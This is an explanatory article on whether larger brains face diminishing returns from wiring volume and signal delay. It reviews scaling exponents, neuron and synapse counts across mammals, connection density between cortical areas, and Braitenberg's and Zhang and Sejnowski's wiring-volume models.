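# Diminishing returns to brain size: wiring, delay and the limits of large neural networks

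## What the argument says and what it rests on

Nerve cells in a brain exchange signals along fibers, which take up space and take time to cross. Diminishing returns to brain size is the hypothesis that these space demands and delays increase as a brain grows, so that each addition of tissue brings less benefit than the one before. Some authors also estimate the size at which the benefit ends. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts it at about 3,500 cubic centimeters for a primate, compared with roughly 1,400 for a living human, and cites an engineering estimate by Peter Cochrane and colleagues of about twice the present volume.

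According to the argument, each added nerve cell increases a brain's capacity but also needs connections. If each cell is to keep reaching the same share of the others, the number of connections has to grow much faster than the number of cells, and the wires soon fill space that cells could have used. If the brain limits its wiring instead, each cell reaches a smaller share of the rest, and signals between distant parts have to pass through more cells on the way. In either case, signals in the bigger brain travel farther and arrive later unless thicker fibers speed them up, and thicker fibers take up still more room. These problems grow as the brain gets bigger, so the next addition may help less than the last.

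All of this rests on the assumption that a larger brain keeps roughly the same plan as a smaller one. Hofman grants that new structures or more specialized areas could change the outcome. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, which quotes the neurobiologist Jon Kaas on the problems of growing brains, lists the need to reorganize the wiring among the drawbacks of a big brain. This suggests that real brains do not simply keep the same wiring plan as they get larger.

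Heat, energy supply and birth also constrain brains. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that energy use rises in proportion to the number of nerve cells, to an estimated 516 kilocalories a day in humans. The argument here concerns wiring and timing, which would still limit a brain with unlimited food and cooling.

### Neurons and their wiring

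A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals on short branches called dendrites and sends its own signal down a longer fiber called the axon. The axon passes the signal to another cell at a contact called a synapse. Castelvecchi describes in *Faster, Smaller, Better* how the signal travels along the axon. Pores in the axon's membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. This changes the voltage, which makes the neighboring channels open, and the disturbance runs down the fiber like a row of falling dominoes.

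Castelvecchi explains why there is little room to make a large brain's wiring finer. Ion channels open at random many times a second. These stray openings do no harm in an ordinary axon, because each channel closes before many atoms get in, but in a much thinner axon a single one would often set off a false signal, making the neuron unreliable.

Myelin is a fatty insulation around some axons that makes signals travel faster but also makes the fiber thicker. Gray matter is mostly cell bodies and local connections, while white matter is mostly long axons, many of them with myelin. In the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, the gray matter lies on the surface and the white matter runs underneath. Hofman puts the total length of connections in the whole human brain at more than 100,000 kilometers.

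The cortex is divided into many cortical areas, each with its own functions and pattern of connections. Hofman notes that vision has about a dozen maps of the visual world, and that hearing and touch have about half a dozen maps each. The corpus callosum, the main bundle of axons joining the two halves of the brain, carries signals between areas on the left and right. The cerebellum, a smaller structure behind and below the cortex, has very densely packed cells. It holds about 80 percent of the neurons in a typical mammal's brain, so it matters whether a neuron count covers the whole brain or only the cortex.

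### Scaling exponents

Most of the evidence on brain size takes the form of a power law, y = a·x^b. Here x might be the number of neurons and y the mass of the brain. The constant a depends on the units. The exponent b, the scaling exponent, says how fast y grows as x grows, because doubling x always multiplies y by 2^b:

- with b = 1, y doubles too, and the amount of y per unit of x stays the same;
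- with b = 1.33, y grows about 2.5 times, so there is about 26 percent more y per unit of x;
- with b = 0.67, y grows only about 1.6 times, so there is about 20 percent less y per unit of x.

When an object grows without changing shape, its surface area increases as the two-thirds power of its volume, so an exponent of about 0.67 is a useful baseline. Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged in this way to human volume would have a cortical surface of about 480 square centimeters. The human cortex has about 2,000 and fits inside the skull because it is folded.

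Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared rodents with primates and found that brain mass grows as the 1.55 power of neuron number in rodents and as the 1.056 power in primates. Ten times the neurons therefore means a brain 35 times heavier in a rodent but only 11 times heavier in a primate. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 35-kilogram brain by the same rule. The exponents differ because rodent neurons, including their branches, get larger on average as they become more numerous, while primate neurons hardly do. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, extended the comparison to 41 species and found the same pattern in the cortex, with an exponent of 1.69 for non-primates combined and 1.09 for primates.

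The primate figure seems to count against the argument for diminishing returns. An exponent of 1.056 means that doubling the number of neurons increases brain mass per neuron by only about 4 percent. Across living primate species, then, the wiring demands of a larger brain do not add much to its total mass. They may still have other effects, such as fewer connections per cell or longer delays.

A scaling exponent describes differences between species and may not hold within a single species. Herculano-Houzel warns against using the primate rule to infer that people with larger brains have more neurons.

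### Brain sizes and neuron counts

The table below relies mainly on one counting method, the isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. The researcher grinds the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain whole, stirs the liquid until it is uniform, and counts the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. An antibody that binds to the nuclei of neurons distinguishes them from those of other cells. The researcher then multiplies the number of nuclei per unit volume by the total volume of liquid to estimate the total.

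The figures for mouse, rat, macaque and human come from Herculano-Houzel's study of brain metabolism. The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives the whale figures and the chimpanzee's brain mass and cortical count. The chimpanzee's whole-brain count is calculated from the primate exponent of 1.056. Brain tissue is slightly denser than water, so a mass in grams is close to a volume in cubic centimeters.

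| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 13 million |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 31 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | about 30 billion (calculated) | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

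Brain size is a poor guide to neuron number when comparing mammals from different orders. The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third of the human number. The minke whale's brain is nearly twice as heavy as a human's but has a fifth as many cortical neurons. "A larger brain" can thus mean more neurons or more volume. The number of neurons determines how many others each one could connect to, while the volume determines how far signals must travel.

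The premise that more neurons bring more capacity gets some support from animals with brains of similar size. A capuchin monkey has a 52-gram brain with 3.7 billion neurons, and a capybara has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion. Herculano-Houzel points to the capuchin's far richer behavior as a sign that the number of neurons matters more than brain mass. This is plausible, but the two animals differ in many other ways.

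Some of these counts are less certain than they look in the table. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons for a different strain of mouse, counted by the same method. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists three studies of the human cortex with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The elephant and whale counts each come from a single animal.

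The main dispute is over neuron counts in whales. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex (nearly all of a large mammal's cortex) of ten long-finned pilot whales, about twice the human number. They used stereology, which involves counting cells inside small frames on thin slices of tissue and scaling the result up to the whole structure. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues think such figures are far too high. An earlier stereological study of the minke whale had given 12.8 billion, four times their own count, and they calculate that it was based on at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per frame.

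That criticism is strong, particularly since the two minke studies roughly agree on the other cells of the cortex, which are common enough for a small frame to catch. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues also argue that 3.2 billion is close to what the rule for non-primates predicts. This is weaker support, because whether whales follow that rule is in dispute. The low count is probably right for the minke whale. For a pilot whale species they have a prediction of 3.0 billion but no count, so a cortex with more neurons than the human one is unlikely but not ruled out.

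### Shrinking returns, an optimum and a ceiling

A "limit" to brain size can mean three quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Diminishing returns can still be positive. Suppose, for illustration, that capacity grew as the 0.67 power of neuron number. Each doubling of the neurons would then multiply capacity by 1.6, and a brain with eight times the neurons would have about four times the capacity, or half as much per neuron. A larger brain would still be more capable at every size, so diminishing returns alone would not limit brain growth in a species that could sustain the extra tissue.

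An optimum is a stronger claim than diminishing returns. It means that beyond a certain size, an added neuron reduces the performance of the rest of the brain by more than it contributes, so total performance falls. To establish an optimum, an author has to define performance and specify how much a given delay or lost connection reduces it. Changing either assumption can move the peak or remove it. Hofman's 3,500 cubic centimeters and Cochrane's doubling are both claims about an optimum.

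A ceiling is a size that no brain of a given design could reach, because some necessary part would have no room left. Geometry alone can establish a ceiling, without any measure of performance. In Hofman's model, the ceiling is well above 3,500 cubic centimeters, where the cortex would occupy the entire brain. But a ceiling applies only to a particular design. The fin whale's brain weighs about 7,100 grams, so a mammal's brain of that mass is possible under at least one design.

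Hofman's wording shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. Hofman writes that beyond the critical size a brain becomes "less efficient", and that this limits any improvement in cognitive power. The second claim does not follow from the first. In the example with the 0.67 power, efficiency, in the sense of capacity per neuron, falls from the first doubling, but total capacity keeps rising indefinitely. Showing that capacity peaks requires a further premise about how quickly the losses grow.

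Returns may not shrink at all, at least over some range. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cognitive ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that a threefold increase may matter more in a brain that is already large. No measurement directly supports this suggestion or the exponent of 0.67 above, which is an invented number. The lack of an agreed scale for cognitive capacity is a problem for both sides.

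### Latency and throughput

Delay is central to the argument, and its effect depends on the brain's task. Latency is the time one operation takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of operations completed per second. A bottling line might take an hour to fill, cap and label each bottle and still produce a thousand bottles a minute. If the line were twice as long and the belt ran at the same speed, each bottle would take two hours, but the line would still produce a thousand a minute.

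An axon is similar. If a neuron sends 50 pulses a second, 50 a second arrive at the far end, whether the axon is one centimeter long or ten. The only difference is that each pulse arrives later on the longer axon. So a larger brain with longer axons has higher latency but not necessarily lower throughput, and with more neurons working in parallel, its throughput may well be higher.

Delay limits the rate of work when each step has to wait for a reply. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two regions, and neither can continue until it receives the other's reply, a round trip takes 20 milliseconds and they can complete at most 50 exchanges a second. At twice the distance and the same signal speed, the maximum drops to 25. A larger brain could run a second pair of regions alongside the first and get back to 50 exchanges a second in total, but each pair would still work at half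 the original rate. When every step needs the result of the last, extra neurons can speed up the job only if they allow it to be done in fewer steps.

Dodging a thrown stone depends on latency, while comparing a face with many remembered faces may depend much more on throughput, if the comparisons can run in parallel. Hofman describes the task of an intelligent system as integrating large amounts of information "in a minimum of time", which requires both high throughput and low latency. A brain of twice the size might handle more information but take longer over each piece, which could make it better at some tasks and worse at others.

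## Why each neuron reaches a smaller share of a larger brain

A neuron in the human cortex has thousands of synapses, but the cortex has billions of neurons. Connection density, the fraction of all possible pairs that have a direct connection, relates the two numbers. For neurons, Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, defines it as

p = M/N,

with N for the number of neurons in the cortex and M for the synapses that each of them has on average. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and 16 billion neurons, p is about one in 1.6 million. The true share is somewhat smaller, because a neuron can form several synapses with the same partner, and some of its synapses link it to cells outside the cortex.

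This is an average over the whole cortex, and close neighbors connect far more often. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* (2026) models the probability of connection as 0.8 for adjacent cells and almost zero for cells half a millimeter apart.

Suppose the human cortex doubled to 32 billion neurons. If M stayed at 10,000, p would halve. To keep p the same, every neuron would need 20,000 synapses, and the total would rise from 160 trillion to 640 trillion. The total is N × M, or pN², so at constant p it grows as the square of the number of neurons. Connecting every neuron to every other is impossible at anything like this size. Even with the current 16 billion neurons, it would take 2.6 × 10^20 synapses. These would fill 1,000 cubic meters at the average synapse density that Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020) measured in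 primates (*Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*).

According to Karbowski, Charles Stevens argued in 1989 that connection density should fall in larger brains because this reduces the amount of axon needed. In *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, Ringo (1991) used an explicit model and gave two reasons for the fall. Keeping density constant would take up a large fraction of any added tissue with connections alone, and the longer axons would slow computation. Ringo also suggested that larger brains, which cannot be as fully interconnected, may be more specialized.

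### How fast the share falls

Karbowski's estimate starts from the observation that a cubic millimeter of gray matter holds about the same number of synapses in small and large brains. The total number of synapses, N × M, is therefore proportional to gray matter volume, V. Dividing by the number of neurons, N, gives the number of synapses per neuron, M ∝ V/N. Dividing by N again gives the share of the brain's neurons that each neuron reaches, p ∝ V/N².

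To work out how N grows with V, Karbowski assumed that every square millimeter of cortical surface has the same number of neurons beneath it in all mammals, and used Hofman's finding that the surface of large, folded brains grows as the 0.9 power of volume. So N ∝ V^0.9, and p ∝ V/V^1.8 = V^−0.8. The human brain has about 615 times the volume of a rat's, and 615^0.8 is about 170, so a human neuron reaches a share of its cortex about 170 times smaller than a rat neuron does. In this calculation, M nearly doubles from rat to human, but N grows more than 300 times.

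The result depends heavily on the assumption that the number of neurons under a given area of cortical surface is the same in every species. In later counts, this number varied between species, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review. *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling* (Changizi, 2001) gives neuron density as inversely proportional to the cube root of gray matter volume, which makes N ∝ V^0.67 and p ∝ V^−0.33. By that scaling, p would be only 8.5 times smaller in the human than in the rat.

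Neuron counts allow a more direct estimate for the rat and human. The human cortex has about 516 times as many neurons as the rat's. With that ratio, V/N² falls about 430-fold, more than Karbowski's figure and far more than Changizi's.

The two exponents probably differ because primates and other mammals follow different rules. If cortical mass grows as N^b, then p ∝ N^(b−2), treating mass as a stand-in for gray matter volume. With the cortical exponents of Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 1.09 for primates and 1.69 for other mammals, ten times the neurons would cut each neuron's share to about an eighth in a primate but only to about half in other mammals. So the compactness of primate brains, which seemed to count against diminishing returns, also makes each neuron's share fall faster. A primate adds neurons without adding much tissue per neuron, which leaves little room for extra synapses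 on each one.

### Counting synapses per neuron

All these estimates assume a constant synapse density. Sherwood and colleagues tested this assumption in 25 primate species by staining a protein found at synapses and counting the stained points in two visual areas, one at the first stage of cortical vision and one involved in recognizing objects. Synapse density varied by a factor of only 1.9 and showed no trend with brain mass, which varied about 500-fold. Neuron density fell as brain mass increased, so synapses per neuron rose, from 671 in a tarsier to 5,081 in a human.

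Part of that range comes from comparing different areas and layers. Within one area and layer, the fitted exponents center on 0.14 to 0.22, so a brain 500 times heavier has roughly two and a half to four times as many synapses per neuron. The data include only one brain for most species. Sherwood and colleagues checked the densities in five species with an electron microscope and again found no significant trend, though a sample of five brains could easily be too small to detect a modest one.

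Studies comparing mice and primates conflict on whether primate neurons have more synapses or fewer. In *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, Loomba and colleagues (2022) traced about 1.6 million synapses in samples from mice, macaques and humans, and found about 12,000 synaptic inputs on a mouse pyramidal neuron (the main type of cortical cell) and about 15,000 on a human one. In 2021, Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues compared 107 macaque neurons with 81 mouse neurons in the visual cortex and found that the macaque cells had two to five times fewer synapses, according to the University of Chicago.

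Two reviews give a much larger number of synapses per human neuron. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* cites a modeling estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses per human neuron in the upper layers, compared with about 10,000 in a rodent. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* gives about 8,000 synapses of all kinds per neuron for the mouse and an estimate three to four times higher for humans.

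Synapse estimates seem to depend as much on the method as on the species. *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.18 billion synapses and 25,700 neurons per cubic millimeter of human temporal cortex, or about 46,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying its figures for the length of a human neuron's dendrites and the number of synapses per micrometer of dendrite gives only about 10,000. Dendrites that enter the tissue from deeper cells and branches cut off during sample preparation may explain some of the gap. The paper's mouse density, 2.66 billion synapses per cubic millimeter, is more than twice its human density and nearly four times the figure in the 2026 wiring model. The evidence for constant synapse density is therefore fairly strong among primates but much weaker between mice and humans.

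So M is not constant, but the uncertainty in it is small compared with the change in N. The human cortex has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex. Even if M rose fourfold from mouse to human, the top of the range in these reviews, p would fall by a factor of about 300. With Loomba and colleagues' figures, it would fall by a factor of almost 1,000.

### Connections between cortical areas

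Most of a neuron's partners are nearby, so p is a poor measure of long-distance communication. Kaas (2000), in *Why is brain size so important*, argues that larger brains cope with the connection problem by becoming more modular, with groups of neurons that connect mainly among themselves. This shortens many connections. Long axons then link the groups, and connection density can be measured between cortical areas instead of between cells.

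Karbowski calculated this second density, Q, for areas in the same hemisphere. Divide a cortex of surface W into K equal areas, and each area into modules of width s. A module here is a local group of neurons, about a thousand in the mouse, that sends at least one bundle of axons through the white matter. Three quantities determine whether area A connects to area B:

- the chance that a bundle ends in B and not in some other area, which is 1/K;
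- the fraction of the cortex within reach, a·L²/W, where L is the average axon length in white matter and a is a constant for the geometry;
- the number of modules in A, which is W/(K·s²).

Multiplying them gives the expected number of modules in A that reach B, n = a·L²/(s²·K²). The areas count as connected if at least one module makes the link, so

Q = 1 − e^(−n).

The surface W cancels out. Module width also seems not to depend on brain size, since the patches that Karbowski used to estimate it measure 0.23 to 0.40 millimeters in five mammals from tree shrews to humans, with no trend. That leaves the ratio L/K. More areas (a larger K) spread the links more thinly, and longer axons (a larger L) compensate.

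Karbowski took K from Changizi's counts in 11 species, where it grows as the 0.4 power of volume. Axon length, L, is harder to estimate because it had been measured directly only in the mouse, at about 3 millimeters. If axons lengthen in proportion to the width of the white matter, L has an exponent of 0.41 to 0.44, and Q hardly changes with brain size. A fit to four species gave L an exponent of 0.26 instead. With that exponent, Q falls from 0.30 in the mouse to 0.08 in the human, while gray matter grows about 6,000-fold.

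Both figures are calculated rather than measured, and both are shaky. Karbowski obtained the rat and cat axon lengths by putting their observed densities into the formula and solving for L, so the fit is not independent of the theory. For the mouse, a separate calculation gave 0.13 with 24 areas and 0.71 to 0.89 with six to eight. The number of areas depends on the anatomist's criteria, and recent counts do not fit the 0.4 power well. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) cites 129 areas in a macaque hemisphere and more than 180 in a human one. The human hemisphere has about nine times the surface area, so Karbowski's exponents would predict 2.7 times as many areas, but the cited count is only 1.4 times as high. The two maps come from different methods, which may account for some of the difference.

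Tracing experiments have since found much higher densities. A researcher injects a dye into one area, the dye travels back along the axons, and the cell bodies it reaches show which areas send connections there. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* (Magrou, Joyce and colleagues, 2024) compares studies that used the same sensitive version of this method. The density was 0.97 in the mouse, 0.62 in the marmoset and 0.62 to 0.66 in the macaque. Karbowski had used an earlier value of 0.15 for the macaque.

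Density still falls by about a third from mouse to monkey. Some of that drop may come from how finely anatomists divide the cortex. *Statistical Analysis of Tract-Tracing Experiments Demonstrates a Dense, Complex Cortical Network* points out that density tends to rise when a map has fewer areas, and the mouse map has far fewer. The same problem may hide a difference between the two monkeys, because the marmoset map has 117 areas and the map of the larger macaque has 91.

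These densities count a link of a few axons the same as a link of millions. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) used diffusion MRI scans of 1,065 people to estimate how many axons each link contains. Diffusion MRI infers the course of fiber bundles from the movement of water in the tissue, and they converted its arbitrary units into axons using microscope counts from the corpus callosum. The median link between two areas in the same hemisphere had about 6,200 axons, while an average area on their 360-area map has about 44 million neurons. Fewer than 11 percent of pyramidal neurons sent an axon beyond the neighboring area.

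A second set of MRI reconstructions gave a median of only about 1,100 axons, and Rosen and Halgren consider their counts accurate to within a factor of ten. The true counts are unlikely to be much higher, though, because the axons they infer would already fill 96 percent of the white matter, leaving no space for many more unless axons are thinner than the microscope counts suggest. Two human areas may well be connected by Karbowski's formula and still have very little capacity to exchange detailed information.

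### How a sparse network keeps its paths short

A signal between two areas without a direct connection can go through a third. Path length is the average number of connections on the shortest route, and Karbowski found that it stays close to two at any brain size: 1.89 for the rat, 1.73 for the cat and 2.01 for the macaque. The approximate formula is

path length ≈ 2 − Q + (1 − Q)·e^(−K·Q²).

A fraction Q of pairs of areas needs one step. Most other pairs need two, because with K areas they share about K·Q² neighbors on average. The last term covers pairs with no shared neighbor, which need a longer route. For the human, 180 areas and a density of 0.08 give an average of about 2.2 steps. At the densities from tracing, the average would be shorter, about 1.03 steps in the mouse and 1.4 in the macaque.

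The formula assumes that links are placed at random, but random links use a lot of wire because many of them are long. A network divided into modules can have paths nearly as short with less wire, as a hypothetical brain of 100 areas shows. If the areas form a ring and each connects to its five nearest neighbors on either side, there are 500 links, about a tenth of all possible pairs, and the average path is 5.5 steps. If the areas instead form ten modules of ten, with every pair inside a module connected and one hub in each module connected to the other nine hubs, there are 495 links, only 45 of them between modules. The average path is then 2.6 steps, compared with about 2.2 for random links at the same density.

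A small-world network has high clustering, meaning that the neighbors of an area tend to connect to each other, but its paths are about as short as those in a random network. Many researchers have described the cortex this way. Magrou and colleagues think the label fits badly because, when 62 percent of all pairs of areas connect, a randomly rewired network is also highly clustered, so clustering no longer distinguishes a small world from a random network.

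They instead describe the cortex with a distance rule, in which the probability of a connection falls exponentially with distance. Relative to brain size, it falls more steeply in larger species. When they extend the rule to apes, elephants and whales, they expect a network closer to the ring, where areas connect mainly to their neighbors and information spreads gradually. Path length would then rise with brain size, contrary to Karbowski's result.

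Tracing studies cannot be used to settle this for humans, because the method requires injecting tracer into a living brain. Diffusion MRI is a poor substitute because it tends to show connections between almost all areas and is weak at identifying the unconnected pairs, which determine path length.

A signal may cross more than two synapses even when the path length between areas is two. The axon that arrives in an area may not end on the neuron that projects to the next area, in which case the signal has to pass through local cells first. Karbowski earlier estimated that individual neurons are about five steps apart in very large smooth brains and 10 or 11 steps apart in very large folded ones, and each step adds time.

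### Whether lower density means less useful computation

If M stays the same, doubling the number of neurons doubles the connections but quadruples the possible pairs, so p falls even though each neuron receives as many signals as before. Returns diminish only if a neuron's value depends on the share of the brain it reaches directly, not just on how many useful partners it has. Neither Ringo's argument nor Karbowski's formula establishes that it does.

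A larger brain could make better use of each synapse, because each neuron has more potential partners. A human neuron with 15,000 synapses has, in principle, far more possible sets of partners than a mouse neuron with 12,000. In practice, its partners are limited to cells whose axons pass close by, and the extra possible wirings help only if development or learning can find the good ones.

The losses are clearest in tasks that combine information from distant areas. In the mouse, the primary visual area exchanges signals with every area that researchers have injected with tracer, including areas for hearing, movement and emotion. In marmosets and macaques, it connects to only about 45 percent of areas, most of them visual. Magrou and colleagues suggest that the mouse's arrangement helps it associate different senses quickly and respond to threats. This arrangement also provides alternative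 routes after an injury. In the invented network with ten hubs, nine-tenths of all pairs depend on a hub to relay their signals, so losing one hub would cut its whole module off from the rest.

In return, separate modules can work on different problems without interfering with each other. Magrou and colleagues argue that abstract thought depends on this. A visual area that receives little input from the rest of the brain can keep a detailed record of what the eyes saw, which other areas can use for different purposes. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the wiring that no one has tested directly. Changeux and colleagues point to another gain, that Hopfield networks, a type of artificial memory network, can store more patterns when they are larger. In the standard version, however, every unit connects to every other, and a growing brain cannot maintain that level of connectivity.

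Researchers have begun to use computer models to study connection density separately from other features of wiring. Wildenberg's group trained artificial networks on tasks while penalizing them for signals and synapses, and the larger networks ended up with sparser connections. This suggests that large brains may be sparsely connected because it saves energy, but it doesn't show how much better the large networks would have performed without the penalty on synapses.

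Kanari and colleagues modeled small pieces of mouse and human cortex from the shapes of real neurons, then deleted connections at random until both models had a connection density of 4 percent. The human model still had about three times as many groups in which every neuron connects to every other in a consistent direction, and its largest group had 13 neurons, compared with 10 in the mouse model. So networks of equal density can differ considerably in structure, although nobody knows how much these groups contribute to thought.

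Comparing mice with monkeys cannot show how connection density affects behavior, because the animals differ in too many other ways, including eyesight and social life. A better test would use the capybara, a rodent with a brain nearly as heavy as a macaque's, and the mouse lemur, a primate with a brain the size of a rat's. Magrou and colleagues expect brain size to determine density in both species, so the capybara's brain areas would be about as sparsely connected as the macaque's, and the mouse lemur's almost as densely connected as the mouse's. If tracing confirmed this, researchers could compare a rodent and a primate of similar density, and two primates of very different density, on the same tasks.

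## How wires crowd out neurons as a brain grows

If each neuron stays connected to the same fraction of the others, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of connections. The added neurons also make the brain wider, so the wires have to be longer, and the extra wire makes the brain even wider.

To see how far this goes, imagine a brain made entirely of wire. It has N neurons with w wires each, and every wire has a cross-section a. The average length of a wire is proportional to the width of the brain, V^(1/3). The volume of wire is the number of wires times their length times their cross-section:

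V ∝ N·w·V^(1/3)·a.

Dividing both sides by V^(1/3) gives V^(2/3) ∝ N·w·a, or

V ∝ (N·w·a)^(3/2).

If each neuron keeps the same number of wires, w and a are constants and V ∝ N^(3/2). Doubling N then multiplies the volume by 2.8, so each neuron takes up 1.4 times as much room. If each neuron instead connects to a fixed share of the others, w must grow in proportion to N, and V ∝ N³. Doubling N then multiplies the volume by eight, so each neuron takes up four times as much room.

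Most brain tissue is wire. *Brain Size and Number of Neurons* (Braitenberg, 2001) reports that axons, dendrites and the small spines on the dendrites make up 72 percent of the gray matter in a mouse's cortex. Cell bodies and blood vessels together make up only 14 percent. One cubic millimeter of this tissue contains 4 kilometers of axon, according to *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003).

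Under the N³ rule, a brain in which every neuron connects to every other would be absurdly large. It would need about N² fibers. Suppose each fiber has a cross-section of one square micrometer and is as long as the brain is wide. Then the brain's volume is V = N²·V^(1/3), so V^(1/3) = N, and its width in micrometers equals its number of neurons. With the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, the brain would be 16 kilometers wide and occupy about 4,100 cubic kilometers, roughly four billion times the volume that the synapses alone would need.

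Changing the details still leaves the brain more than a kilometer wide. Braitenberg takes half the brain's width as the average fiber length, which reduces the width to 11 kilometers. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite simulations in which random openings of ion channels set a minimum axon diameter of about 0.1 micrometers. With fibers that thin and as long as the brain is wide, the brain would be 1.4 kilometers across. According to Neuroscience News' *Distant Regions of the Human Brain Are Wired Together*, the real human cortex has almost 2.5 billion long-range axons, or about one for every hundred billion in the imaginary network.

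Every neuron can connect to every other only in very small networks. By Braitenberg's formula, a thousand neurons wired this way would fill 0.35 cubic millimeters, a reasonable size for a small cluster of nerve cells. The 10 million neurons Braitenberg assumes for a mouse would need 350 cubic meters.

### Four ways to wire a brain

Braitenberg calculated the volume of a brain under four wiring schemes and compared the results with real tissue. In all four, he treated the brain as a mass of fibers of equal thickness.

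| Wiring scheme | Volume grows as | Closest match in real brains |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron has the same length of fiber in every brain | N | Granule cells of the cerebellum |
| Each neuron's fiber length equals the brain's width | N^(3/2) | Whole brains of several mammals |
| Every neuron connects to every other | N³ | None known |
| Every compartment connects to every other | N^(3/2) | White matter of the cortex |

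The cerebellum shows that a brain structure can gain neurons without needing more space for each one. Its granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain, send out fibers that run a few millimeters in each direction, whatever the size of the animal. These fibers cross the whole cerebellum in the smallest mammals but only part of it in larger ones. Across five species, Braitenberg found that the density of granule cells hardly changes with the volume of the cerebellum. This may help explain how an elephant can have 250 billion neurons in its cerebellum. But this arrangement works only where neurons do not need to reach distant parts of the structure. The number of Purkinje cells, the large cells that receive signals from the granule cells, rises only as the 0.63 power of the cerebellum's volume, so they become sparser as it grows.

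If fibers span the brain, its volume grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of neurons, so neuron density falls as the cube root of brain volume. Several anatomists had measured this pattern in the 1950s. Braitenberg's formula also gave realistic absolute sizes. It put 10^8 neurons in a cube one centimeter wide, about right for a rat, and 10^10 in a cube 10 centimeters wide, about right for a large primate. Later neuron counts undermine the second result. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, which would need 25 liters under the same formula. Most of those neurons are cerebellar granule cells with short fibers, so it is fairer to apply the formula to the cortex alone. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, which would need 2 liters, but it weighs only about 1.2 kilograms.

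The compartment scheme divides N neurons into √N groups of √N neurons each. Every neuron in a group sends one long fiber to a different group, so N long fibers are enough to connect each group to all the others. The human cortex would have about 126,000 groups of 126,000 neurons each. Braitenberg points out that such a group would be about a millimeter wide, similar to the cortical columns in which physiologists find neurons with similar responses.

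If fibers are half as long as the brain is wide, white matter should have a volume of 0.35·N^(3/2) cubic micrometers. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) reports the volume of white matter dissected from gray in several rodents. For the mouse, the formula gives 18 cubic millimeters, which matches the measured volume. For the human cortex, it gives about 700 cubic centimeters, compared with roughly 540 if white matter makes up 44 percent of the cortex, as Laughlin and Sejnowski report. But for the capybara, it gives 1.9 cubic centimeters, and the measured volume is 10.

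Even a good match in volume would not show that the brain has such compartments, because other arrangements with the same total fiber length would fill the same space. Braitenberg calls the agreement astonishing because real white matter runs in distinct bundles and does not look like uniform wiring between all parts.

The volume also depends on where the neurons are. Murre and Sturdy's *The connectivity of the brain* (1995) compared designs that mix neurons and fibers with designs that put the neurons on the outside of a sphere and the fibers inside. The second arrangement, which resembles the cortex and its white matter, takes up less room.

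### How fast white matter grows

In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski used a similar calculation to explain why larger brains have proportionally more white matter. Their derivation, which Laughlin and Sejnowski restate, assumes that:

- each square millimeter of cortex sends the same number of long axons into the white matter in every species;
- the average length of these axons grows as the cube root of gray matter volume, G;
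- their average cross-section does not change.

Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, with thickness growing as G^0.10, so the cortical surface grows as G^0.90. The number of long axons is proportional to the surface, and their length grows as G^(1/3). Multiplying the two gives a white matter volume W ∝ G^(0.90 + 0.33) = G^1.23. If the cortex were equally thick in all mammals, its surface would be proportional to G, and W would grow as G^(4/3).

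Zhang and Sejnowski compared this with data from 59 species, from shrews to elephants, and measured an exponent of 1.23 ± 0.01, so ten times as much gray matter comes with 17 times as much white matter. White matter's share of the cortex rises from about 8 percent in the mouse to 44 percent in the human.

Braitenberg combined the 4/3 rule with the compartment scheme. If white matter volume W scales with the number of neurons N as W ∝ N^(3/2), and gray matter volume G scales as G ∝ W^(3/4), then G ∝ N^(9/8). Doubling the neurons would multiply gray matter by 2.2 and white matter by 2.8, so most of the increase in volume per neuron would come from long axons.

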